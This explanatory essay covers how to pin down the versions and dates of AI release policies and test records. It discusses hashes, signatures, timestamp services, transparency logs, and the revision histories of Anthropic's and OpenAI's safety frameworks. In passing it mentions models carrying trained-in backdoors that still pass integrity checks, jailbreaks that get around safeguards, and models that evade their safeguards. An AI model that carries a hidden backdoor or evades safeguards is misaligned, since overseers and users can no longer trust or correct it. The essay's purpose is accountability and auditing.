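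When the developer signs also matters for evaluation results. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature shows what NVIDIA published but, for Llama, does not show whether Meta produced the same weights. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, with another attestation at publication, because an insider could alter the model between training and release. If M's testers worked on a checkpoint in March and the developer signed the release in May, the signature would not show whether the two had the same weights. The testers would have to hash the files they loaded, and someone would have to compare that hash with the one in the release manifest.

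### Hashing a policy

The documents that set the pass mark need the same treatment. OMS can cover any directory, and NVIDIA already uses it for *agent skills*, folders of instructions, scripts and reference material for AI agents. A developer could presumably sign a policy and its annexes in the same way, but deciding which bytes count as the policy is harder than signing them.

If a publisher offers a policy as a web page, a PDF and a plain text file, each file has a different hash, even if every word of the policy is the same. The web page contains menus and formatting code. A PDF often records when it was created, so exporting the same document twice can give two hashes. Formats can also differ in content, as in NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, whose Markdown edition (a lightly formatted text version of the page) opens with several lines of links that the web version lacks.

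A hash also doesn't distinguish a correction from a substantive change. Whether the developer of M fixes a comma in its policy or raises the pass mark from 95% to 97%, the policy gets a new hash. Readers have to compare the texts to find out whether the pass mark changed.

Converting a text to a canonical form before hashing it can remove some of the accidental differences. The publisher might specify one character encoding, one kind of line break and no spaces at the ends of lines. Two people whose files differ only in these ways should then get the same hash. But any rule that removes differences may remove one that matters. If a conversion to plain text drops superscript formatting, a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations becomes 1026. Automatic paragraph numbers can also disappear, so readers can no longer tell what "as required by section 4.2" refers to.

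It is probably safer to choose one published file as the authoritative version, keep it unchanged and hash it as it stands. The publisher can add a second hash of the canonical text for people who have only the web page. Someone also has to archive the file, because nobody can reconstruct a text from its hash. Readers don't have to trust the archive, because they can check its copy against the published hash. A web archive may not be enough, because web archives often rewrite a page's links, which changes the hash.

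### Annexes and links

A policy's main text can stay the same while its requirements change. If the policy refers to thresholds in a separate annex file, the developer can lower a threshold without changing the main document's hash. A link to a web page causes the same problem, and the page may not belong to the developer.

The Coalition for Secure AI's paper on signing gives its date, 29 September 2025, on the cover, along with a 40-character version identifier that looks like a Git commit hash. But for background on AI supply-chain risks, the paper links to a companion document on the `main` branch of the group's repository. The branch can change, so a reader who opens the link today may see a different text from the one originally cited. This does little harm here because the companion document is only background, but in a release policy, a change to the linked text could change whether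 a model passes.

A policy made up of several documents can be hashed in the same way as a model with several files. The publisher lists the main text, annexes and linked documents in a manifest, with the hash of each, and uses the root hash to identify the whole policy. The manifest doesn't have to include every document the policy mentions. A reasonable test for including one is whether a change to it could change a decision under the policy.

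Some policies deliberately refer to whatever edition of a standard is current. Fixing that reference to one edition would change what the policy means. Evaluators should instead record the edition that applied on the day of the decision and its hash.

### Ways to cite a policy

| Citation | What it identifies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | The edition to which the publisher gave that number | The publisher can correct the text and keep the number |
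| URL | Whatever the server returns at the time | The page can change or disappear |
| Commit identifier | All files in a repository at one point in its history | The reader needs access to the repository and has to know which file is meant |
| SHA-256 hash | The exact bytes of a file or manifest | The reader needs a copy, and a trivial edit produces a new hash |

Of these identifiers, most people can read only the version number. They can see that version 2.1 came after 2.0, whereas hashes have no order. URLs are convenient but break easily. For example, a reader of NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reported on the company's forum that the link to the OMS specification did not work.

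A commit identifier is better for a policy kept in Git because it also covers the annexes in the same repository. It includes the author's name, the date and the preceding history in what it covers, so two commits with identical files can have different identifiers. Many repositories still use SHA-1 identifiers. Git has added protection against the known attack, but SHA-256 is a better choice where the publisher itself might cheat.

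These citations fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. A report on M could give the policy's title and version number for human readers, a URL and an archived copy for finding the text, and a SHA-256 hash for checking it. If the hash no longer matches the file at the URL, the reader knows to use the archived copy.

### What a hash leaves open

A file's content can't be read from its hash, so a developer can publish the hash of secret weights or an internal policy now and later show an auditor the file it belongs to. However, outsiders can still discover the content if they can guess it. If they know the whole policy except for a pass mark between 1% and 100%, they can hash all 100 possible versions and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

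A signature shows who approved the file, but not that the file is safe. NVIDIA tells users of its signed agent skills to read the security scan as well. Tan and colleagues warn that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a rare input. If the developer trained a backdoor into M before signing it, every exact copy of M will contain the backdoor and still pass verification.

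A hash is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Developers often *quantize* weights, storing each number with fewer bits to save memory. The quantized files have new hashes even if the model still refuses 95% of harmful requests. Converting a model to another file format or splitting it into different pieces also changes the file hashes, even though every number stays the same. Hashing each tensor (a block of weights) instead of each file could give the same values after the files are split differently, but not after quantization. The design of Sigstore's software allows for hashing tensors, but so far the software supports only files and parts of files.

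The Coalition for Secure AI says producers must therefore sign every quantized or fine-tuned version anew. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) also addresses the gap between signed and quantized models. A producer can record how such versions are related. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard for tracing the origin of images and video. Under this guidance, the record for a fine-tuned model lists the base model and the fine-tuning data as "ingredients", each of which can have its own hash. The hashes identify the ingredients but don't prove that the producer made the new model from them.

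Software can partly test such a claim. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares the weights of two models for features that tend to survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relations between the numbers that represent different tokens. To save time, it first compares the models' architectures and treats those with identical specifications as related. That shortcut looks questionable, since Help Net Security explains that unrelated developers use the same building blocks and that an architecture file does not show whether anyone copied the weights. Even a correct match establishes only a common origin, so a fine-tuned copy of M could match M and still refuse almost nothing.

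Finally, a matching hash does not show that anyone used the file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking the signature immediately before the software loads the model into memory, which leaves less time for someone to swap the file. But customers of a hosted service can't see that check. Sharif also notes, in a draft technical standard for AI attestations, that Sigstore signs model files in storage but does not cover what a model produces when it runs.

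## How can a version's date be proved?

A hash identifies a policy but doesn't show when that policy existed or applied. A developer that has already seen model M refuse 95% of harmful requests could therefore cheat by writing a policy with a pass mark of 95% and putting last month's date on it. A policy has several dates, and a sceptic needs evidence of the right one to rule this out.

### The dates of a policy and a test

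An organisation may finish writing a policy weeks before its board *adopts* it as the organisation's rule, and may publish it later still. The *effective date*, from which the policy applies, can come before or after publication. The policy stops applying when a newer version supersedes it, and a reader can't learn that date from the old text. A test also has several dates: the day testers run it, the day someone signs the record, and the day a report gives the result, sometimes months later.

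The dates attached to the EU's technical rules for timestamps span more than six months. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, the European Commission presented a draft on 15 April 2025 and took comments until 13 May. The Commission adopted the final text on 29 September and published it the next day. According to a reprint of the text, *eIDAS*, the rules enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which was 20 October. Someone who applied the September text to a timestamp from 10 October would be using rules that were not yet in force. Some other EU acts apply only from a date after they enter into force.

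Evaluation reports can go wrong in the same way. An April report might measure a February test against a policy the board adopted in March.

### Why a written date proves little

The date on a computer file is trivial to change (Bruce Schneier, *Applied Cryptography*, chapter on O'Reilly's site). Paper is harder to fake, and a digital file has nothing comparable to the numbered, sewn-in pages of a laboratory notebook. Those pages make it difficult to add an entry later without leaving traces (Haber and Stornetta, 1991, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*).

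An author's signature doesn't prove a version's date, because the date is part of what the author writes and signs. If a developer writes "1 March" on a policy in April and signs it, the signature will still be valid even though the date is false. The date of a Git commit has the same weakness, since it comes from the author's own computer.

Verification software can also accept unverified dates. OSV's *sigstore has insufficient validation of integration timestamp during verification* (2026) describes a flaw in Sigstore's Python software before version 3.6.0. The software checked a log entry's time against a signed time if one was available, but otherwise accepted the entry's time without checking it. OSV rates the flaw as low severity.

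A trusted outside service can sign a timestamp for a version, but if the service is dishonest, it could sign a false date for a friend. Haber and Stornetta wanted dates that even the service couldn't fake.

### Linked timestamps

Their solution makes each certificate depend on the one before it. In the *n*th request, a client with the identity number IDₙ sends a hash, yₙ. The service returns a signed certificate:

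Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time, and Lₙ carries over data from the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Once the service has handled the next request, it also tells the client who made it.

Suppose the hash of M's policy is request 501. Certificate 501 then contains the hash from request 500, and certificate 502 has to contain the hash of M's policy. Someone who doubts the date checks the signature on certificate 501, then asks client 502 for their certificate and looks for the policy's hash there. They can continue checking in either direction, with client 503 and later clients or client 500 and earlier ones.

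The service can't give the policy a later date, because a certificate with that date must contain hashes that clients have not yet sent. It also can't backdate an April policy to March, because the next certificates from March would have to contain the policy's hash, and other clients already hold those certificates without it.

The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of requests long enough to exhaust the most suspicious checker. Publishing the chain's latest hash makes this much harder, because the false chain would have to lead to the published hash. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) reports that a company called Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times. Libraries therefore already have the published hashes on paper.

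People who use the chain don't have to trust the service to be honest, but they do depend on some clients keeping their certificates. Haber and Stornetta's scheme in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* similarly depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available. A chain also dates a document only to the interval between its neighbours, so if a service gets one request a week, its dates are not much use for settling a dispute about days.

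Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the document's hash selects *k* clients, who must each sign the time. To fake the time, someone needs a hash that selects only accomplices. If a tenth of all clients are dishonest and *k* is 20, finding one takes about 10²⁰ attempts on average. The drawback is that the selected clients have to respond promptly to each request.

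### Timestamp authorities

A simpler arrangement is to trust the service that signs the timestamps, called a *timestamp authority*. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), specifies how it works. It is usually cited as RFC 3161.

1. The requester sends the hash and the name of the hash function. Adams and colleagues recommend adding a nonce, a large random number that the requester uses only once.
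2. The authority returns a signed token with the same hash and nonce, a serial number and the time in UTC.
3. The requester checks the signature, the authority's certificate and the hash. They also check the nonce or the time, in case someone has replayed an old reply.

The token's "policy" field identifies the authority's own security rules, not the document that M's developer wants to date. The authority checks only the length of the hash and leaves the requester's name out of the token, so the token doesn't show who submitted M's policy, or even that the file is a policy.

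A token can include a margin of error for its time. Suppose the authority stamps a policy at 12:00:00 and a test record 1.5 seconds later, each accurate to within a second. The gap is smaller than the combined margin of two seconds, so nobody can be sure which token came first unless the authority guarantees that its tokens are always in order. This seldom matters in disputes about policies, which are usually about days, but it could matter where software updates a policy and runs a test in quick succession.

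Anyone who relies on a token has to trust that the authority's clock is right and that its private key is secure. A thief with the key could issue tokens for any past date, which would make the genuine tokens suspect too. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of every token, or that users get tokens from two authorities.

Keys and hash functions also become less secure over time, so a record that has to last for years needs a new timestamp over the old one, added while the old method is still secure. Haber and Stornetta explain that this preserves the original date because the new timestamp shows that the old certificate existed before anyone could have forged it, so it must be genuine.

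Sigstore's *Timestamps* advises signers to timestamp the signature rather than the file. Sigstore's signing certificates expire after ten minutes, so a buyer who checks M a year later has to know that the developer signed it within those ten minutes. A timestamp on the signature shows this, and it also shows that the file existed by then, since the signature depends on the file.

### Transparency logs

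A transparency log keeps a public list of everything people submit, unlike an authority's separate tokens. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe an experimental log design for the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. They note that the mechanism could log any data, so a developer could use it for policies.

The submitter sends an entry and gets back a signed timestamp, which in effect commits the log's operator to including the entry within a fixed delay. The log arranges its entries in a hash tree, like the one for a model's files. It regularly signs the root, the number of entries and the time together, producing a *signed tree head*. The submitter can later ask for an *inclusion proof*, the few hashes that connect the entry to the signed root.

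A *consistency proof* shows that the log has not changed or removed anything since an earlier tree head. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and the log now has seven. The log sends the auditor *k*, which covers the first four entries, *i*, which covers the fifth and sixth, and *j*, which covers the seventh. Leaving out some marker bytes in the specification, the auditor computes:

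old root = H( k | i )

new root = H( k | H( i | j ) )

Both calculations use the same *k* and *i*, so if their results match the saved root and the new signed root, the first six entries are the same in both trees. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

The entry's time still comes from the log's own clock, and entries need not be in strict chronological order. But an auditor who saved a tree head on 10 March knows from their own calendar, without relying on the log's clock, that every entry in that tree existed by that date.

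A dishonest log could show one list to the auditor and a different one to everyone else, and each list would pass its own consistency checks. People could discover this by comparing the tree heads they received. Laurie and colleagues leave the method of comparison outside their specification, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Someone also has to read the log, because it doesn't detect bad entries by itself.

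Sigstore's log, Rekor, shows why it helps to record entries and timestamp them in separate systems. The first version of Rekor took the time from its internal clock and stored it outside the log's Merkle tree, and Sigstore acknowledges that someone could have changed the time without being detected. The second version doesn't supply signed times, as Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains, so the signing software gets them from a timestamp authority. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a project that refuses to sign for the new log without such a timestamp. Sigstore also tells users to keep the inclusion proof they receive on upload, because it periodically freezes the log and starts a new one.

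### Before and after

All these mechanisms can show that the bytes behind a hash existed by a certain date, though the bytes may be much older. A timestamp doesn't show that the policy was in force, or that the developer had no other version. M's developer could get genuine timestamps for two policies on the same day, one with a pass mark of 95% and one with 97%, and later present whichever suits the test result.

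Proving a record's earliest possible date requires including something in it that nobody could have known in advance. A note that contains Saturday's winning lottery numbers, for example, was almost certainly written after the draw. Linked timestamps use the hashes of earlier requests for this purpose, and a tester could include the latest root of a public log in the record. If that root appeared at time *a* and the record has a trusted timestamp *t*, the tester finished the record between *a* and *t*.

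This works only for things that depend on the value. A tester could run M in February, paste a root from 12 March into the record and get a timestamp the same day. The record would then date from 12 March even though the test was run in February. It would be better to use the value to choose the questions, for example by drawing 1,000 requests from a pool of 100,000. The tester could not know before 12 March which requests would be drawn. A timestamp would still not prevent them from running the whole pool in advance, if they had the resources, or from inventing the replies.

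Haber and Stornetta point out that if any time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only against backdating. To show that the document is also no older than its stamp, stamping must be part of creating it. Their example is a telephone switch that requires data from the previous call before it will process the next one.

### A timeline in March

Suppose version 1 of the developer's policy requires M to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and version 2 requires 97%.

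- On 1 March, the board adopts version 2.
- On 10 March, the developer enters the hash of version 2 in a public log.
- On 12 March, an outside tester runs the test, and M refuses 950 of 1,000 requests.
- On 15 March, version 2 takes effect.
- On 20 March, the developer releases M.

M met version 1, which applied when it was tested on 12 March, but not version 2, which applied when it was released on 20 March. Unless version 2 has a transitional clause that accepts results obtained under version 1, the developer should not have released M.

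| Party | What it can prove | What it cannot prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text of version 2 existed by 10 March | The board adopted that text on 1 March |
| Log operator | The hash was in the log by 10 March | The hash belongs to a policy, or the policy is in force |
| Tester | The test record existed by 12 March, if it has a trusted timestamp | The test took place as the record describes |
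| Customer | M was on sale by 20 March, with a dated copy of the signed release | Version 2 applied to the release |

The developer can't use the log to refute a claim that someone changed the pass mark in the nine days after 1 March, for example on 8 March. The developer could have avoided this problem by logging the hash on the day of adoption.

It is more important that the log entry came before the test. The tester can show this without comparing clocks, by using a log root that already covers version 2 to draw the questions. The developer then can't have chosen the 97% after seeing this result, though it might have run a similar test privately in February.

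### Effective dates

None of this evidence establishes that version 2 took effect on 15 March. An effective date is set by a body with the right to decide it, so examining the file cannot reveal it.

The board therefore has to sign a statement. It should give the policy's title, version number and hash, the date the board adopted it (1 March), the date it applies from (15 March) and the version it replaces (version 1). The statement also needs a trusted timestamp. A timestamp of 10 March shows that the board announced the start date in advance, but if the timestamp is 25 March, somebody may have thought of the explanation after the release.

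A cryptographically valid signature does not show that the signer had the authority to approve a policy, since the engineer who maintains the company's website could also produce one. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a conceptual preprint by an independent researcher, lists what others must be able to verify separately before they rely on a recorded approval, including the approver's identity and role, the scope of their authority, any delegation and the version of the policy.

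A properly signed statement doesn't rule out another one with a different date, so readers need a log of all versions and statements. If versions are numbered consecutively, a reader who finds 2.0 and 2.2 knows to ask about 2.1. A log cannot show what nobody has submitted, but Brömme proposes measuring coverage by dividing the number of required records that exist by the number that should exist. If the board's minutes mention six policy decisions and the log has statements for five, coverage is 5/6. The count of six must come from outside the log, because otherwise the missing statement would be left out of both numbers.

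A stricter approach is to count only versions that are in the log. Laurie and colleagues intend for browsers to eventually reject website certificates that do not appear in a log, which would effectively force issuers to log them. A release gate could reject unlogged policies in the same way. The developer with a private 95% version could not then use it, even if its timestamp was genuine.

Official collections of law already keep successive versions. The UK government's legislation site offers the EU's eIDAS law on electronic identification and trust services, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), in its original form and as it stood on 31 December 2020. The site carries a warning that its revised texts may not be fully up to date. A policy log should carry a similar warning if new versions are added late.

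### Amendments that apply to the past

Suppose that on 25 March the board decides the 97% was a typing error and adopts version 2.1, which restores 95% and applies from 15 March. If the developer corrected the old entry, M's release would appear to have complied all along. The record should keep two dates for each version and add a new row for each change. Here the developer logged the board's statement about version 2 with its hash.

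| Version | Pass mark | Applied from | Recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 15 March | 10 March |
| 2.1 | 95% | 15 March | 25 March |

Under the current rules, the pass mark for 20 March is 95%, and M passes. To find out what rules the developer's staff had to follow on 20 March, an auditor ignores every row recorded after that day. The remaining rows give a pass mark of 97%, so the staff released a model that fell short of it. Brömme wants audit findings to name the exact policy version so that a later reviewer can distinguish the rule in force at the time from changes made afterwards.

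A trusted timestamp can support the "recorded on" date, but only the board can supply the "applied from" date. The board may have a good reason to make a retroactive correction, such as a real typing error. Its own rules, or the law, determine whether it is entitled to do so after the release.

### Qualified timestamps in the EU

Under Article 41 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a court may not reject a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or because it is not *qualified*, the law's term for one that meets stricter requirements. For a qualified timestamp, the law presumes that the date and time are accurate and the data intact, so someone who disputes the date would normally have to produce evidence against it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, says this presumption holds throughout the EU.

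A qualified timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes. It also needs an accurate time source linked to UTC and an advanced electronic signature or seal. The Commission's rules of September 2025 name the technical standards, and only services that follow those standards are presumed to meet these requirements. A token in the RFC 3161 format is therefore not automatically a qualified timestamp.

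In the March example, a qualified timestamp from 10 March would make it hard to deny in an EU court that the text of version 2 existed by then. The presumption doesn't cover the effective date. If the board also got a qualified timestamp for its signed statement, it could show that it had announced the 15 March effective date in advance, but a court would still have to decide whether the board had the authority to set it.

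## Which policies govern an AI system, and how are their versions recorded?

The developer in the March example had one policy with one pass mark, but several policies apply to a real AI system at once, and each determines something different.

- A *safety framework* decides whether the developer may train or release a model, and with which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.
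- A *behaviour specification* describes how the model should answer. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec.
- A *usage policy* sets out what customers may do with the model.
- *Software-enforced rules* decide whether a particular request or action may go ahead, for instance whether an AI agent may delete a file.

"M complied with the policy" could refer to any of these. If a user asks M for help with a cyberattack, the usage policy forbids the request, the behaviour specification describes how M should decline, and a rule in the serving software may block the request before it reaches M. None of these three determines whether the developer was right to release M. A report therefore has to name the document as well as its version.

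### Anthropic's record of the RSP

Anthropic lists nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on its website, from 1.0 (19 September 2023) to 3.4 (8 July 2026), each with its effective date. For five of them it also offers a redline, a copy that marks the changes from the previous version. Version 3.4 was still the newest on 13 November 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a changelog covering every version.

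In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before its effective date and to record what changed. Its promise to keep the policy on its website covers only the current version, though it has kept the old ones there too. The board has to approve every change, but the website doesn't show the approval dates, or a hash or signature for any version.

Citing "the current RSP" with a link to Anthropic's list of versions can lead readers to the wrong version. The newest version listed was 3.3 on 1 July 2026 and 3.4 a week later. A reader who then followed the link from a report dated 1 July would have to notice the date and pick the older file.

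Redlines, where they exist, are the better source for what changed between versions, because Anthropic's two summaries don't always agree. On its website, Anthropic describes version 3.1 as containing two minor updates, neither of which significantly changes the substance. In the changelog, it lists three points and acknowledges that one of them, a new definition of a capability threshold, involves "some substantive changes". On the website, Anthropic also describes version 2.1, which has no redline, as a set of minor clarifications. In the changelog, it adds that it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before developing models at the level below.

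The RSP also depends on other documents. Much of what Anthropic plans to do about risk is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which changes on its own schedule. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old goals with their dates. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It completed the goal on 6 October and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October, while the RSP stayed at version 3.4 throughout the month. Anyone who wants to pin Anthropic's commitments on a given day therefore needs that day's Roadmap as well as the RSP version.

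Old versions also help readers interpret newer ones. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to keeping its "ASL-3 protections", but only earlier versions define AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by lists of required controls.

### What "complied" meant before and after version 3.0

Anthropic (2026) said version 3.0 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, was meant to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest and make the company's decisions more transparent. Version 3.0 rewrote the policy completely and changed the conditions under which Anthropic must hold back a model.

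Under an edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the rewrite, Anthropic could deploy a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. These rules applied regardless of what other companies were doing.

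The version 3 policy makes the duty to delay depend on competitors. The terms are in an appendix, which in version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations:

1. Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must wait until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
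2. There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their reduction of risk.

Suppose M is highly capable, the safeguards are unfinished, and a careless competitor will have a similar model next month. Under the earlier rules, Anthropic could not release M without reducing the risk. Under version 3.4, neither situation applies, so releasing M would not breach the appendix. Anthropic would still have to publish an analysis of M's risks if M were significantly more capable than the models it had already analysed. If its case in a Risk Report relied largely on the risk that competitors create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, would have to approve that report.

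Now suppose the competitor is a year behind. The first situation applies, and Anthropic has to wait. The same model with the same safeguards can therefore be held back in January and be free for release in June. To check whether Anthropic complied, an auditor needs to know what Anthropic believed about its competitors at the time and on what evidence, none of which is recorded in M's configuration.

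Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but the two claims of compliance are still not equivalent. The old rule was about the risk from Anthropic's own models. Since version 3.1, the new policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances. It also asks for more disclosure, including a Risk Report every three to six months, but an outside review about once a year will check only whether Anthropic followed the main procedures.

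Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. In 2024, version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. A round of tests run four months after the previous one would therefore have broken version 1.0 but complied with version 2.0.

### Changes shortly before a decision

Anthropic put version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The new version amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 security standard has to withstand. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

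Anthropic calls this a minor revision. It explains in the changelog that it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argues that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affect the risk. Even if this is right, "Opus 4 meets the ASL-3 security standard" is a weaker claim under version 2.2 than under 2.1, and a reader who doesn't know the version can't tell which attackers it covers.

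The timing was similar in July 2026. Version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated AI research on 8 July, a week before the date on which Anthropic's August Risk Report assesses its models. Anthropic says the change mainly settles a question that had come up in discussion. The threshold is now not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make it much faster than it would otherwise be.

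Suppose a capability index rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. This year it would have risen by only 5 without AI, because other sources of progress are slowing, but AI's contribution keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect. But version 3.4 also requires the pace to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly, so the index would have to rise by 20 points.

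Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been hard to define. Its reason for excluding steady progress makes sense, since a steady trend gives less cause to expect an acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on what changed in the RSP, including two revised thresholds. Readers need that section to compare the report with the one from February, because "not crossed" can mean something different in each.

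OpenAI's framework changed even closer to a launch, the day before OpenAI released its model o3. The first edition (OpenAI, 2023) was a beta dated 18 December 2023. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is marked "Version 2" and "Last updated: 15th April, 2025" on its first page. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk. A statement that a model was "released in line with the Preparedness Framework" therefore also needs a version number.

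OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new edition as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Several experts praised it, Fortune reports, for its clearer risk categories and its emphasis on newer threats such as models that evade their safeguards. The critics had several complaints:

- OpenAI no longer tracked persuasion as a category, because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive".
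- *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the structure more sensible but complained that the sections on safeguards did not specify how much assurance they must provide, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".
- OpenAI could now adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk did not rise. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews significantly.

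These dates show that the month or year of a policy is sometimes too coarse, since anyone assessing a release from April 2025 has to know the day. They don't show that OpenAI rewrote its framework in order to release o3, because new editions have to appear at some time.

### Do release documents name the version?

Developers often refer to their framework without a version number. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold that "our RSP" sets for AI research. Anthropic's list of effective dates shows that version 2.2 was in force that day; version 3.0 replaced it two weeks later. Readers can identify the version only because the statement has an exact date and Anthropic publishes the list.

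OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra "under our Preparedness Framework". The sentence links to the framework but doesn't give its version, so if OpenAI published a new edition at the same address, the link would no longer lead to the edition it had used.

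A policy's name can also become ambiguous. "OpenAI's safety framework" has had two possible meanings since 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The separate Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

### Usage policies and behaviour specifications

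Usage policies have the same problem with dates, as Anthropic's October 2026 revision shows. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reported that the revision was the first in more than a year and that its new ban on cruelty towards Claude would apply from 12 November. Until then, the revised policy was published but not yet in force.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, Anthropic also changed its requirements for high-risk uses in health, law and finance at the same time, and now requires a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. A customer's medical product could therefore have passed a compliance check in October and failed the same check in late November without any change to the product or to Claude.

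A policy can also come after the system feature used to enforce it. Anthropic says it will enforce the ban on cruelty mainly through Claude's ability to end conversations, which some Claude models have had since August 2025. A tester who saw Claude end an abusive conversation in September 2026 was not seeing this rule enforced, because the rule didn't exist yet. The ban also makes an exception for model testing and research, so evaluators who insult Claude on purpose should not be violating it.

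OpenAI publishes its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, in dated editions, which makes an edition easy to cite. A specification can also affect results under another policy. In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development logs for training processes or data that don't fit Claude's public constitution, but the plan doesn't specify an edition of the constitution. If Anthropic amends the constitution, the same training data could go from acceptable to suspicious, so each finding should include the edition that the search used.

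### Outside trackers

Outsiders can keep their own record of policy edits. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' policies. ConductAtlas (2026) does too, and it gives each version it captures a timestamp, a version number and a 64-character hash. These records are independent of the developer, so they can reveal changes it didn't announce.

The entries for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework show why it matters what the tracker hashes. The hash changed between 18 and 21 July 2026, and again by 11 August. Both times, the only change was a link to a featured article. In July, a link to an article about long-horizon models replaced one about teenagers' access to AI, and ConductAtlas correctly described this as an editorial update. In August, another article appeared first, and ConductAtlas wrote that the framework "now leads with" it, as if the link were part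 of the policy.

A more serious problem is that ConductAtlas seems to track the web page announcing the framework rather than the linked file that contains it. It counts eight sentences both before and after the August change, which is very short for a safety framework. If it tracks only the announcement page, OpenAI could rewrite the whole framework without changing the tracker's hash, while the tracker would still report a change whenever the page featured a new article. A tracker should hash the file that contains the policy and record that file's address.

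The new August link was to an article dated 10 August, and the tracker captured it just after midnight on 11 August, so the tracker seems to check about once a day. It could miss an edit that a company makes and reverses within a few hours.

### Rules that software enforces

Programs apply some policies thousands of times a day, and no person reads the policy before each decision, so the program has to record which version it used.

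Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program for enforcing such rules, loads them in *bundles*, which are archives of rules and the data they need. Whoever builds a bundle can include a label of their choice, called a *revision*, in its manifest. When OPA decides on a request, it can log a decision ID, the time, the input, the result, and the name and revision of each bundle. An auditor who questions a decision can then look up the revision, fetch that bundle and run the same input again.

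The revision label of an Open Policy Agent (OPA) bundle identifies a policy version only if each label belongs to one bundle. The label can be any text, so somebody could change a rule and reuse the old label. Using a Git commit identifier or a hash as the label avoids this. OPA can also check signed bundles.

Some rules depend on facts that the program can't find in the request. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an AI agent collect signed statements of such facts before it takes a risky action. Before releasing software, for example, the agent would need statements from the testing, code review and security systems. A program then applies a fixed rule, which requires that the tests have passed and cover at least 80% of the code, two people have approved the code, no comments are unresolved, and there are no serious vulnerabilities. Each statement is tied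 to one requested action and expires, so the agent can't reuse last week's security scan.

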